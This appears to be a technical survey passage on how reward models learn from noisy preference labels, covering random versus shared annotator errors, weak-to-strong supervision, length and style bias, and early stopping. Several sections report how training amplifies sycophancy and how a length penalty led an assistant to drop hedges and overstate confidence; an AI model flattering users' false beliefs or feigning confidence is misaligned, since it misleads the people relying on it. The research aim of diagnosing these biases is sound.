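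Flipping the labels of close pairs had mixed effects. When the 30% of pairs with the smallest predicted margins were flipped, a running robot scored 182, compared with 473 under uniform flips, but a walking robot scored 498, compared with 363. Those flips also follow a fixed rule, the margin cutoff. When flips were instead random but more likely for similar clips, the walking robot scored 360 at the 40% noise rate, compared with 120 under uniform flips. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips have similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. Each result averages five runs that often differed by more than 100 points, so single comparisons are unreliable.

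The same study also tested errors that were not simulated, although they came from AI models, not people. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, judged which of two images showed a pole closer to upright. The 7-billion-parameter version was wrong on 45.8% of pairs, yet an agent trained with a reward model based on its labels still learned to balance the pole fairly well. The agent scored −201, where higher is better, compared with −2,237 under uniform flips at the same rate. Most of the errors were on pairs of similar images, so the labels on clearly different pairs remained informative. The 32-billion-parameter version was wrong on 7.0% of pairs. Its errors did more harm than uniform flips (the agent scored −158, compared with −22), but this comparison rests on a single run.

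For text, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) offers indirect evidence. It used language models in place of human annotators and flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of their labels. An imperfect reward model can pick worse responses when it has too many to choose from. This happened only when at least 25% of the labels were flipped. The paper suggests that random inconsistency may be an important part of how models learn from human preferences. It did not measure when the models fitted the flipped labels.

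Errors tied to a feature also seem harder to correct. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this in a simulation where the true preferences were known. Ordinary DPO had a relative error of 0.632 with random label flips and 0.666 with flips tied to an irrelevant feature. A variant that gives less weight to suspect pairs lowered the error to 0.381 for random flips, but only to 0.526 for feature-tied flips.

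Song and colleagues come closest to measuring this on real preference errors. Their model ranked 71% of clean pairs and 41% of likely errors in HH-RLHF in the labeled order. If the likely errors had been random flips of pairs like the clean ones, and the model had not memorized any, it should have agreed with only about 29% of their labels. The extra 12 points could mean that the model had learned some of the annotators' habits, or only that the errors fell on more closely matched pairs, where its rankings are closer to chance. Flipping labels on equally close pairs in the same training run would help distinguish these explanations.

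## What happens when many annotators make the same mistake?

In the toy model, a random flip takes so long to fit because only one pair pushes on the weight that could fit it. Suppose instead that the 2,500 wrong labels have a common cause. In each of those pairs the worse response is longer, and the annotator chose it for its length. In the other 7,500 pairs the two responses are equally long. The reward model now has a second shared weight, w, for length, and the margin of a wrongly labeled pair is

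m = −u + w + v_i

At the start, all the pairs with wrong labels push w in the same direction:

dw/dt = 0.25 × 0.5 = 1/8

The initial speed of w is half that of the shared preference weight u and 2,500 times that of a private weight. Doubling the dataset halves the speed of every private weight but doesn't change the speed of w.

The model no longer takes a long time to fit the wrong labels. Because u grows faster than w at first, the margins of the wrong labels fall, but only to about −0.16 after roughly 3 time units, where the model still gives the wrong labels a probability of 46%. After about 8 time units the margins are back at zero, and from then on the model favors the longer, worse response. With random flips, the margins took about 17,700 time units to return to zero. The model will also favor the longer response in pairs it has never seen, so it is not just memorizing the wrong labels.

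Even the short early phase can disappear. If the network detects a difference in length more easily than a difference in quality, w has a larger coefficient c, and the length part of the margin initially grows at a rate of c²/8. Once c exceeds about 1.4, this growth outpaces the downward pull of u, and the margins of the wrong labels rise from the first step. Merdjanovska and colleagues saw something similar when their name-finding model followed real labeling errors from the first epoch on.

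The example is extreme in that no correct label counts against the longer response. Suppose the other 7,500 pairs also differ in length, with the better response longer in half and shorter in half. The worse response is then longer in 6,250 pairs, of which annotators labeled 3,750 correctly and 2,500 wrongly. Ignoring private weights, the model settles at a 60% probability for the better response on these pairs and never favors the worse one.

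Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because the same fraction of them will contain the mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about working conditions that affect many annotators at once. In its example, a bias raises the chance that annotators prefer one of two equally good responses from 50% to 53%. A Bradley-Terry model then learns a reward difference of about 0.12 between the two responses, however many pairs it trains on.

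### A weaker model as the annotator

An experiment at OpenAI suggests that reward models can pick up such mistakes within a single epoch. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how well people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. They proceeded as follows:

- Fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on real labels, and have it label new examples.
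- Train a larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
- Train another copy of the larger model on real labels, to serve as a ceiling.

They then measured how much of the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling the student had closed:

performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one as good as the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10%. It almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

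A weak supervisor's errors are largely shared errors, because a single network makes all of them. The students' accuracy over time roughly followed the pattern in the toy model. When supervisor and student were close in size, reward-model accuracy typically rose throughout training. When they were far apart, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. Stopping each run at its best point, which requires real labels, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, meaning the student recovered another 5% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. If the supervisor were 60% accurate and the ceiling 75%, this would add 0.75 points of accuracy. On the language tasks, the same kind of stopping raised PGR by 15 points.

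Early in training, then, the reward models learned more that was right than wrong, but even stopping training at the best possible point left most of the gap. Either they had already learned many of the supervisor's errors by then, or the supervisor's labels contained too little information about the preferences it had failed to learn.

No pair had come up twice when accuracy began to fall, so repeated training on the same pairs was not the cause, but memorizing pairs on first sight could have done damage. The students' predictions on test inputs are better evidence that they had learned a rule. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. The students often agreed with it noticeably more than that, so they must have made some of the same mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes may have occurred because the same inputs were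 hard for both models.

Larger students made fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This is compatible with the drop in accuracy when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, because a larger student can exceed its supervisor's accuracy by more early in training, lose some of that gain, and still end up copying fewer errors than a small student. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. They warn that human errors may be easier to imitate, since future models will probably represent human behavior in detail.

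In preliminary tests, remedies for random label noise such as dropout, stronger weight decay and a loss function designed to tolerate noisy labels did not significantly improve results. On the language tasks, it helped to add a loss term that rewards confidence in the student's own predictions when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modeling, the best method was to train the student further on unlabeled text before training it on the supervisor's labels, but the student still performed far below the ceiling.

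### Equal error rates, different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. These experiments used classification tasks, not preference pairs.

In the first experiment, the student was a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor that provided its labels used only some of those features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. When the team instead flipped labels at random to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

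Another experiment combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reached roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the shared ones.

For the second experiment, they fine-tuned language models on several versions of each dataset, all with as many wrong labels as a weak supervisor would produce. With random flips, accuracy on the true labels often improved throughout training, and the models hardly learned the flips. With the weak supervisor's own errors, accuracy often improved at first, before the models began to fit the errors. The models fitted the wrong labels much faster when they were on the longest prompts.

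The last experiment made imitation trivial by adding to every prompt a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer as someone's opinion. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the extra loss term. Only the ease of copying had changed, since the supervisor's labels were exactly as accurate as before and the students had the same knowledge of the task.

A supervisor's errors follow a pattern, unlike random flips, but the pattern is more complicated than an obvious rule, so a pretrained model often learns some of the correct answers before it learns the errors. Whether this also happens with human annotators depends on how simple their shared mistakes are.

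### Weak supervision after 2023

Later work found the same overfitting on other tasks, and also found that removing too many doubtful labels can hurt performance. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained large models on a smaller model's solutions to math problems. They sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only problems on which the small model mostly gave the same answer. Stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point it made the large models worse because it removed hard problems. On the MATH dataset, the average difficulty of the problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

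Their solution was to have the partly trained student answer the discarded problems, and to put back those it answered consistently. With Llama 3 70B on grade-school math, ordinary training on the weak labels gave 75.2% accuracy, filtering gave 80.3%, and putting those problems back gave 81.5%. But a consistency filter only removes problems that the supervisor answers inconsistently, so it can't remove a mistake that the supervisor makes every time.

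In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) returned to reward models, using supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to label response pairs for 8-billion-parameter students. They tested the students on the dataset used for training and on others with different annotators and prompts. PGR was often far above 10% and sometimes far below zero, but it means little here because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was at most about 5 points and in some cases under half a point.

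A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, a set of helpfulness comparisons, was 1.7 points more accurate than its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and 1.5 points more accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Early stopping raised these gains to 2.5 and 3.8 points. A penalty that kept the model's final-layer representations close to those from pretraining raised the gains to 3.6 and 8.2 points. If the student's main problem were fitting errors late in training, early stopping should have worked about as well as the penalty. Training probably also moved the student, from early on, toward features that predicted labels only in HelpSteer3.

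The supervisors' errors explain only a small part of the students' difficulty with new datasets, though. Averaged over the experiments, ordinary students scored 6.4 points below a ceiling on new datasets, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points of this gap to weak supervision. Students trained on the original labels had most of the same gap. Each dataset's annotators have their own habits, and a model that learns them does well on test pairs from those annotators and less well elsewhere. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the style of their responses, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the habits contribute.

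### Length

The best-documented habit is preferring the longer response. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD has synthetic preferences between responses that a language model wrote under helpful and unhelpful instructions. The longer response won more often in all three, though not by much. The team measured how strongly each model's scores correlated with length among eight responses to the same prompt, then trained again on data balanced so that longer and shorter responses won equally often:

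| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

To see where the correlation came from, they recorded the margin of every training pair over several epochs. Most margins stayed close to zero, and length usually explained the large ones. The label usually favored the longer response when the model confidently agreed with it, and almost always favored the shorter one when the model confidently disagreed.

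After several passes over the second group of pairs, the model still ranked them against their labels, as the toy model does with random flips before it memorizes them. But many of these labels were presumably correct. When an annotator chose a short, accurate answer over a long, padded one, that choice went against the pattern in most other labels, and the model treated it like noise. If a developer stopped training early or discarded the pairs with the lowest margins, such choices would be among the first lost.

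Singhal and colleagues left out the first epoch because its margins were noisy, so their analysis doesn't show that the models learned length before anything else. The correlation of 0.72 between the WebGPT model's scores and length also doesn't show that the model overrated length. A model that had learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time would score the longer answer in each pair about 0.23 higher, and its scores would correlate almost perfectly with length. The WebGPT model's high correlation and small margins both suggest that it had learned little besides length. Its accuracy also fell almost to chance when the training data was balanced by length, which suggests the same thing, although balancing also removes training pairs.

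More recently, in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the curated Skywork data and tested it on RM-Bench. For each prompt, this benchmark has a correct and an incorrect response, each in a short, a detailed and a Markdown-formatted version. The model ranked 87.6% of pairs correctly when the correct response had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect response had the more elaborate style.

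The effect depended on the subject. In math, the three figures were 88.7%, 60.6% and 21.4%. On requests that a model should refuse, they were 99.1%, 98.6% and 96.9%. Refusals are easy for a reward model to detect, so style hardly matters there, but subtle mathematical errors are hard to detect, so most of the rankings depend on style. We would expect this if reward models rely on the easier pattern, as the toy model did when length had the larger coefficient.

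### Agreement with the user

Annotators may also prefer responses that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes or wants to hear, and a common explanation is that human feedback rewards it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this reward in three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between two models' responses; and Community Alignment, which has judgments from annotators in five countries. A language model judged how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

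The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

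Annotators' overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. People clearly favored responses that supported a user's invalid moral or interpersonal claim only in Chatbot Arena. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general from pairs in which agreement was right. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, the model's weight on agreement grows quickly and also raises the scores of responses that endorse false claims, which would make the model sycophantic even if no annotator had made a mistake.

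Training an assistant against the reward model can turn a mild taste into a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for standard RLHF, in which the ideal trained model gives response y the probability

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π_base is the model before this training and β is the strength of optimization. They prove that under weak optimization, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing and reward have a positive average covariance on prompts that express such beliefs. For a single prompt, this means that agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones.

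In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 35.5% of comparisons and lost 24.9%. If agreement were the only difference between responses, a Bradley-Terry model would score the more agreeable one about 0.35 higher. An assistant that agreed half the time before training would then agree 59% of the time at β = 1, which matches the annotators' rate, and about 85% of the time at β = 5. The reward model in this example has fitted its labels perfectly and memorized nothing. The later optimization causes all of the amplification, so stopping reward-model training at the right moment would not prevent it.

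### Mistake or preference?

Whether such a taste is an error depends on what the labels are for. In the toy model, w could equally stand for how much of the topic a response covers. The equations would be the same and the model would learn the weight just as early, so the course of training doesn't show whether many people share a mistake or a preference.

One test for an error is whether annotators would change their choice if they knew what they had missed. Few of Anthropic's crowdworkers would have preferred the replies with broken links if they had clicked the links, so those labels were errors. Someone who picks a longer answer because it explains more would not change their choice. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, since longer answers can be more informative. On WebGPT questions, assistants they trained with a reward based only on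 length beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for assistants trained with the learned reward model. But language models judged those comparisons, and they may also favor longer answers, as people do.

Labels that favor agreeing with the user are harder to classify. A user who has quarreled with a friend may prefer to hear that the friend was in the wrong, and may still prefer it after learning the friend's side. The label records a real preference, but a developer may not want an assistant that satisfies it. The differences between datasets also suggest that annotators' instructions matter. HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, Chatbot Arena users voted for whatever they liked, and Community Alignment was designed to study people's values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these settings put people in different roles,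 which could explain why supporting an invalid claim helped a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Factual claims can at least be checked, so if annotators were supposed to judge accuracy, a label that favors a false statement is wrong however many of them chose it.

### Correcting a shared error

Since a reward model doesn't learn shared errors last, developers have to know which error they are looking for. Averaging several reward models does not reveal it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that ensembles fall short because their members often share systematic errors, and that most other corrections deal with a single known bias. The ten reward models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues used to find suspect labels in HH-RLHF have the same limitation. If all ten have learned to favor longer responses, they will agree with labels that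 wrongly prefer the longer response and flag correct labels that prefer the shorter one.

One way to correct a known bias is to add training pairs whose labels it can't predict. Singhal and colleagues added pairs that matched a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt, so that relevance determined the label. The correlation between reward and length fell in all three datasets, from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, and accuracy did not fall. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties, choosing those that most reduce a model's reliance on the unwanted feature. If two responses are equally good but differ in length, any reward for length increases the loss on that pair, so training pushes the weight on length toward zero.

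Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted training pairs to reduce a reward model's reliance on style. They estimated how each pair affected the model's loss on RM-Bench pairs where style helped and on those where it misled, then gave more weight to training pairs that reduced this reliance. They swapped the labels of the pairs that received negative weights, about 5% of the total. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when style favored the wrong response and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it favored the right one, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

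The correction also reduced accuracy on requests that an assistant should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2% when the correct response had the more elaborate style and from 92.2% to 75.4% when the styles matched. The wrong response to these requests is typically a short refusal, so favoring the longer response is usually right. The researchers traced the damage largely to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The correction applied to the whole dataset, so it could not treat these pairs differently from those in which favoring length was a shared error.

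Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but the assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the assistant could earn a higher reward under the length penalty by dropping hedges.

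Length and sycophancy are also linked. When eight language models responded to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophancy, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant increase in their own experiment. They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. None of these works reported enough about changes in the trained assistants' other habits to show whether a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another, and none measured the assistants' confidence.

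## When should reward-model training stop?

Stopping early can keep a reward model from memorizing wrong labels, but it does little about errors that are consistent enough for the model to learn as a general rule. Most developers stop after one epoch because validation loss tends to rise in the second. That is a reasonable default, but some reward models improve with a second epoch. Overfitting after one epoch doesn't prove that a model has started to fit annotators' errors.

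### What developers report

Ouyang and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch. Validation loss soon got clearly worse with more epochs, but changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

Even one epoch was too much when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because the same response then appeared in up to eight separate training steps. After the first step, the model could start to memorize the response and use that to fit later pairs. When all the pairs from a prompt are in one batch, the model scores each response once and all the gradients come from those scores, so no pair benefits from an earlier update on another. Batching the pairs this way greatly improved both validation accuracy and loss.

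A single ranking mistake can also produce several wrong labels. If a labeler misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last, eight pairs are mislabeled, and the model can fit all eight by memorizing that one response as bad. Batching the pairs together doesn't correct the labels, but the model trains on all eight at once instead of in separate updates.

The AI company Cohere had worse trouble. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on its language model for businesses, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models trained on the same data for a second epoch, and attributes it to memorization. The company therefore trains in two stages on different data:

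- **Stage one:** one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabeled by an ensemble of reward models.
- **Stage two:** about 350,000 high-quality pairs, with smaller batches and a peak learning rate about 13 times lower. If the ensemble's label contradicted the human one, the pair went to stage one instead.

Both stages use soft labels, which give the probability that one response is better. In stage two, the most trusted pairs get a label of 0.999 and trusted ties get 0.5. The Bradley-Terry loss for a soft label q is lowest at a margin of ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 6.9 for 0.999, 1.4 for 0.8 and zero for a tie. With an ordinary label, which only names a winner, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so every further pass over the data pushes the margin higher. Relabeling with an ensemble should correct many random errors, but it keeps any error that the ensemble's members share.

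Some developers stop after one epoch based on earlier work. *RLBFF* (2025) cites two papers as evidence that Bradley-Terry models tend to overfit after one epoch, so it trains all its models that output a score for only one epoch. It trains its generative reward models, which judge a response by the probability of the word "Yes" or "No", for three epochs.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides the most useful test of this convention. The paper introduces a benchmark on which reward models mostly have to pick the one correct response out of four, and it also trains about 120 reward models. In the table, "Tulu" and "Qwen" are language models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. The Tulu data contains 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data contains 80,000 curated pairs.

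| Starting model | Data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tulu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two runs with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so differences of about a point may be noise. On the Tulu data, a second epoch helped the Tulu model at both lower learning rates, but every extra epoch hurt it at the highest rate. The best number of epochs therefore depends on the learning rate. One epoch at the highest rate takes larger steps in total than three epochs at 0.000003, and it produced a worse model.

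GPT-4o's labels are probably more consistent than crowdworkers', so a reward model would have fewer random errors to memorize in a second epoch. The result may not carry over to a dataset as noisy as HH-RLHF.

The effect of extra epochs also depends on how the reward model is used. At the highest learning rate, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the average score from 51.5 to 48.0 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. When the developers used the same two models for reinforcement learning, the resulting assistants scored 60.7 with the one-epoch model and 60.2 with the three-epoch model. But the developers reported the best checkpoint from each reinforcement-learning run, which could hide damage that appeared later.

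Other projects report a plateau. For *FLOORA* (2026), a language model for architectural design, the reward models' validation accuracy rose quickly in the first few thousand steps and then leveled off. Learning speed also depends on the loss. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared several losses on 40,000 pairs. Its own method passed 71.75% validation accuracy after a quarter of an epoch, a level that standard Bradley-Terry models barely reached, if at all, after one and a half epochs. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and probably limits memorization.

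### What a rising validation loss means

Validation loss can rise because the model is memorizing errors, but also because it is memorizing correct pairs or because its margins have grown too large.

Suppose a reward model ranks every validation pair correctly, and 25% of the validation labels are wrong at random. If the model always scores the better response 1.1 higher, it predicts a 75% chance for that response, which is how often the labels agree with it, and the loss is 0.56. If all the scores double, the model predicts 90% and the loss rises to 0.65, even though no ranking has changed. If the original scores triple, the loss reaches 0.86, above the 0.69 of a model that gives each response a 50% chance.

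Inflated scores don't change which of several responses a reward model ranks highest. In reinforcement learning, doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling the strength of optimization, but a developer can compensate by halving that strength. Memorization is harder to undo because it can change how the model ranks new pairs.

Accuracy is therefore better evidence of memorization than loss. Accuracy fell after the first epoch in Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models, so inflated margins can't be the whole explanation for those models. But many of the pairs they memorized probably had correct labels. Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Cohere report later epochs separately for correct and incorrect labels, so we can't tell from the collapse they saw which kind their models had memorized.

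### Responses that were compared only once

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, argue that reward models overfit because annotators rarely compare some responses. Their example has three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators, who choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once.

The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between A and B. The single comparison between A and C has a 27% chance of favoring C. If it does, the loss is lowest when C scores infinitely higher than A, and an assistant trained on these scores will choose C. If it favors A, the best-fitting gap is still infinite, so the model greatly overestimates the probability that A is preferred to C.

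One step of gradient descent avoids this. If all scores start out equal, each score after the first step is proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. With typical results, A has 731 wins and 270 losses, including the unlucky one against C. The three scores are proportional to 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C, so A is clearly best. But the scores still depend on how often annotators compared each response. B and C are equally good, but B scores much lower because it has lost to A so many times.

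In most preference datasets, nearly every response appears only once, so the example applies better to rare features than to individual responses. C's score corresponds to a private weight in the toy model.

The remedy softens the labels during training. After each epoch, every label moves toward the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability

Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.7. In the toy model with 25% random flips, a reward model that has learned only the shared pattern gives a correct label a probability of 75% and a flipped one 25%. After one epoch, the correct label falls to 0.83 and the flipped one to 0.48. If the predictions stay the same, the next update lowers the flipped label to 0.32, which favors the better response. When annotators share an error, the reward model may give the wrong label a probability of 60%. If that prediction stays the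 same, the label falls to 0.72, then 0.64, and never drops below 0.6.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on responses from HH-RLHF, with new labels sampled from the probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Smaller models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training. With smoothing, their test loss kept falling until it converged. All the label errors were random, because the 6-billion-parameter model defined the truth. Random errors are therefore enough to cause overfitting at about the point where developers usually report it, although Zhu and colleagues note that bias may also contribute in real data.

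Smoothing doesn't remove the need to stop. The equations Zhu and colleagues use to analyze it settle only when both responses have the same score and the label is one half, so training forever would turn every learned preference into a tie. In their experiments, they also returned to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after each epoch.

### Scores that keep growing

A reward model can overfit without any wrong labels at all. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, used the reward model ArmoRM as the standard of truth for both training and testing, so by that standard the training labels presumably contained no errors. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs, and their diagnosis starts from how a reward model computes its score:

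r = ‖W‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

Here h is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, W is the weight vector of the final layer, and ψ is the angle between them. The length of W stayed close to 1 throughout training. The margins grew because the representations of the two responses moved farther apart. These distances grew larger and more uneven with each epoch. Hong and colleagues consider this uneven growth the main cause of overfitting in reward models.

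Their evidence for this is mixed. As they predicted, a loss that widens margins even more than Bradley-Terry performed worse. But a loss that divides out the size of the scores also did worse in every test, so the size must contain some useful information. Their own remedy, which penalizes the square of the average score in a batch, agreed best with ArmoRM on both familiar and new kinds of data. It isn't obvious why, because the penalty doesn't directly limit margins (scores of 10 and −10 average to zero).

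On RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% when style favored the wrong answer, but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% when style favored the right answer. The penalty seems to have reduced the model's reliance on style, but overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Skywork had trained the model without a penalty, so other differences in training may have contributed.

### The first epoch as a validation set

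During the first epoch, a developer can measure held-out loss without a separate validation set, because training computes the loss on each new pair before using that pair to update the weights. In HH-RLHF, the last tenth of the epoch contains about 16,000 new pairs, enough to estimate accuracy to within about 0.7 points.

This also helps to interpret errors. If a reward model near the end of its first epoch agrees with a wrong label on a pair it has not yet trained on, it cannot have memorized that pair. It has either learned a rule that favors the wrong response or ranked a close pair wrongly by chance. This reasoning fails in the second epoch, because the loss on each pair also reflects how much the model has memorized it. Verhoeven and colleagues saw training loss drop suddenly at the start of each new epoch, and the size of that drop is a rough measure of memorization.

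A pair the model sees for the first time counts as held-out only if related pairs are kept together. HH-RLHF, for example, often has several pairs from the same conversation, so a model that has trained on one of them has already seen part of the text of the others.

The loss on examples the model is seeing for the first time also relies on labels from the same annotators as the training data. When Burns and colleagues trained large models on a weaker model's labels, accuracy on the true labels sometimes fell well before the end of the first epoch. The loss on weak labels the large models hadn't yet seen could have kept improving while accuracy fell, because the large models were learning to predict the weaker model's labels, including its mistakes.

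### Validation labels with random errors

An ordinary validation set has this same weakness, but it works well if the errors are random. Suppose a share e of its labels is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy A agrees with the labels at a rate of

A × (1 − e) + (1 − A) × e

If 25% of the labels are wrong (e = 25%), a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 80% has a measured accuracy of 65%, and one with a true accuracy of 78% has a measured accuracy of 64%. The better checkpoint still scores higher on average, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

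Noise in the validation labels halves the gap between the two checkpoints, so a developer needs about four times as many validation pairs to detect it. If the checkpoints rank 10% of pairs differently, it takes about 1,000 clean pairs or 4,000 noisy ones for the gap to reach two standard errors. In general, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

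Validation loss is less reliable than accuracy here. If m is a pair's margin measured against the true label, reversing the label adds exactly m to the loss. On average, then,

noisy loss = clean loss + e × average true margin

A noisy validation set therefore penalizes a model for being confident in correct rankings. In the earlier example, where the model ranked every pair correctly, doubling the scores raised the loss on the noisy labels from 0.56 to 0.65 but lowered the loss on the true labels from 0.29 to 0.11. Stopping when noisy validation loss is lowest gives a model whose confidence matches how often annotators agree with it, but an earlier or later checkpoint may rank responses better.

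### Validation labels with shared errors

With shared errors, even accuracy can favor the wrong checkpoint. Suppose that in 20% of validation pairs the worse response is longer and annotators chose it for its length, and that the other labels are right. Compare an early checkpoint with a later one that has learned to favor length:

| Checkpoint | Right on correctly labeled pairs | Right on mislabeled pairs | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
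|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 70% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Late | 82% | 20% | 69.6% | 81.6% |

The late checkpoint appears to be 11.6 points better but is actually 8.4 points worse. A larger validation set would only increase confidence in the wrong checkpoint.

Validating on labels from different annotators helps if their habits differ from those of the training annotators. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the remaining group with 69.6%. About three points of apparent accuracy came from the habits of particular labelers. This comparison would not detect a habit common to all five groups.

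When annotators make the same errors, developers need a validation set whose labels have been carefully checked. It can be fairly small if the errors cause a large drop in accuracy. One or two hundred pairs would be enough to detect the 8.4-point drop in the example, if the two checkpoints disagree on 15% to 25% of them. Most of the work is in checking the labels, since someone has to open the links, work through the math and judge whether a long answer really contains more information. The pairs should also be a random sample of the data, because a developer who keeps only the pairs on which all annotators agreed will keep the errors they all made.

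But choosing the best moment to stop may not help much. Burns and colleagues gained little on reward modeling even when they used correct labels to choose it, and Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same for recognizing names in text. If the model learns an error that annotators share from the start of training, every checkpoint will have it, and the checked pairs may be more useful for identifying the error than for choosing a checkpoint.

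### Tracking memorization without clean labels

A developer with no clean labels can still measure how easily a model memorizes. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, developed a test for image classifiers that needs only unlabeled images. At each point in training, they do the following:

1. Take a batch of images and give them random labels.
2. Make a copy of the network and train it on this batch for one step.
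3. Record how much the loss on the batch falls, then discard the copy.

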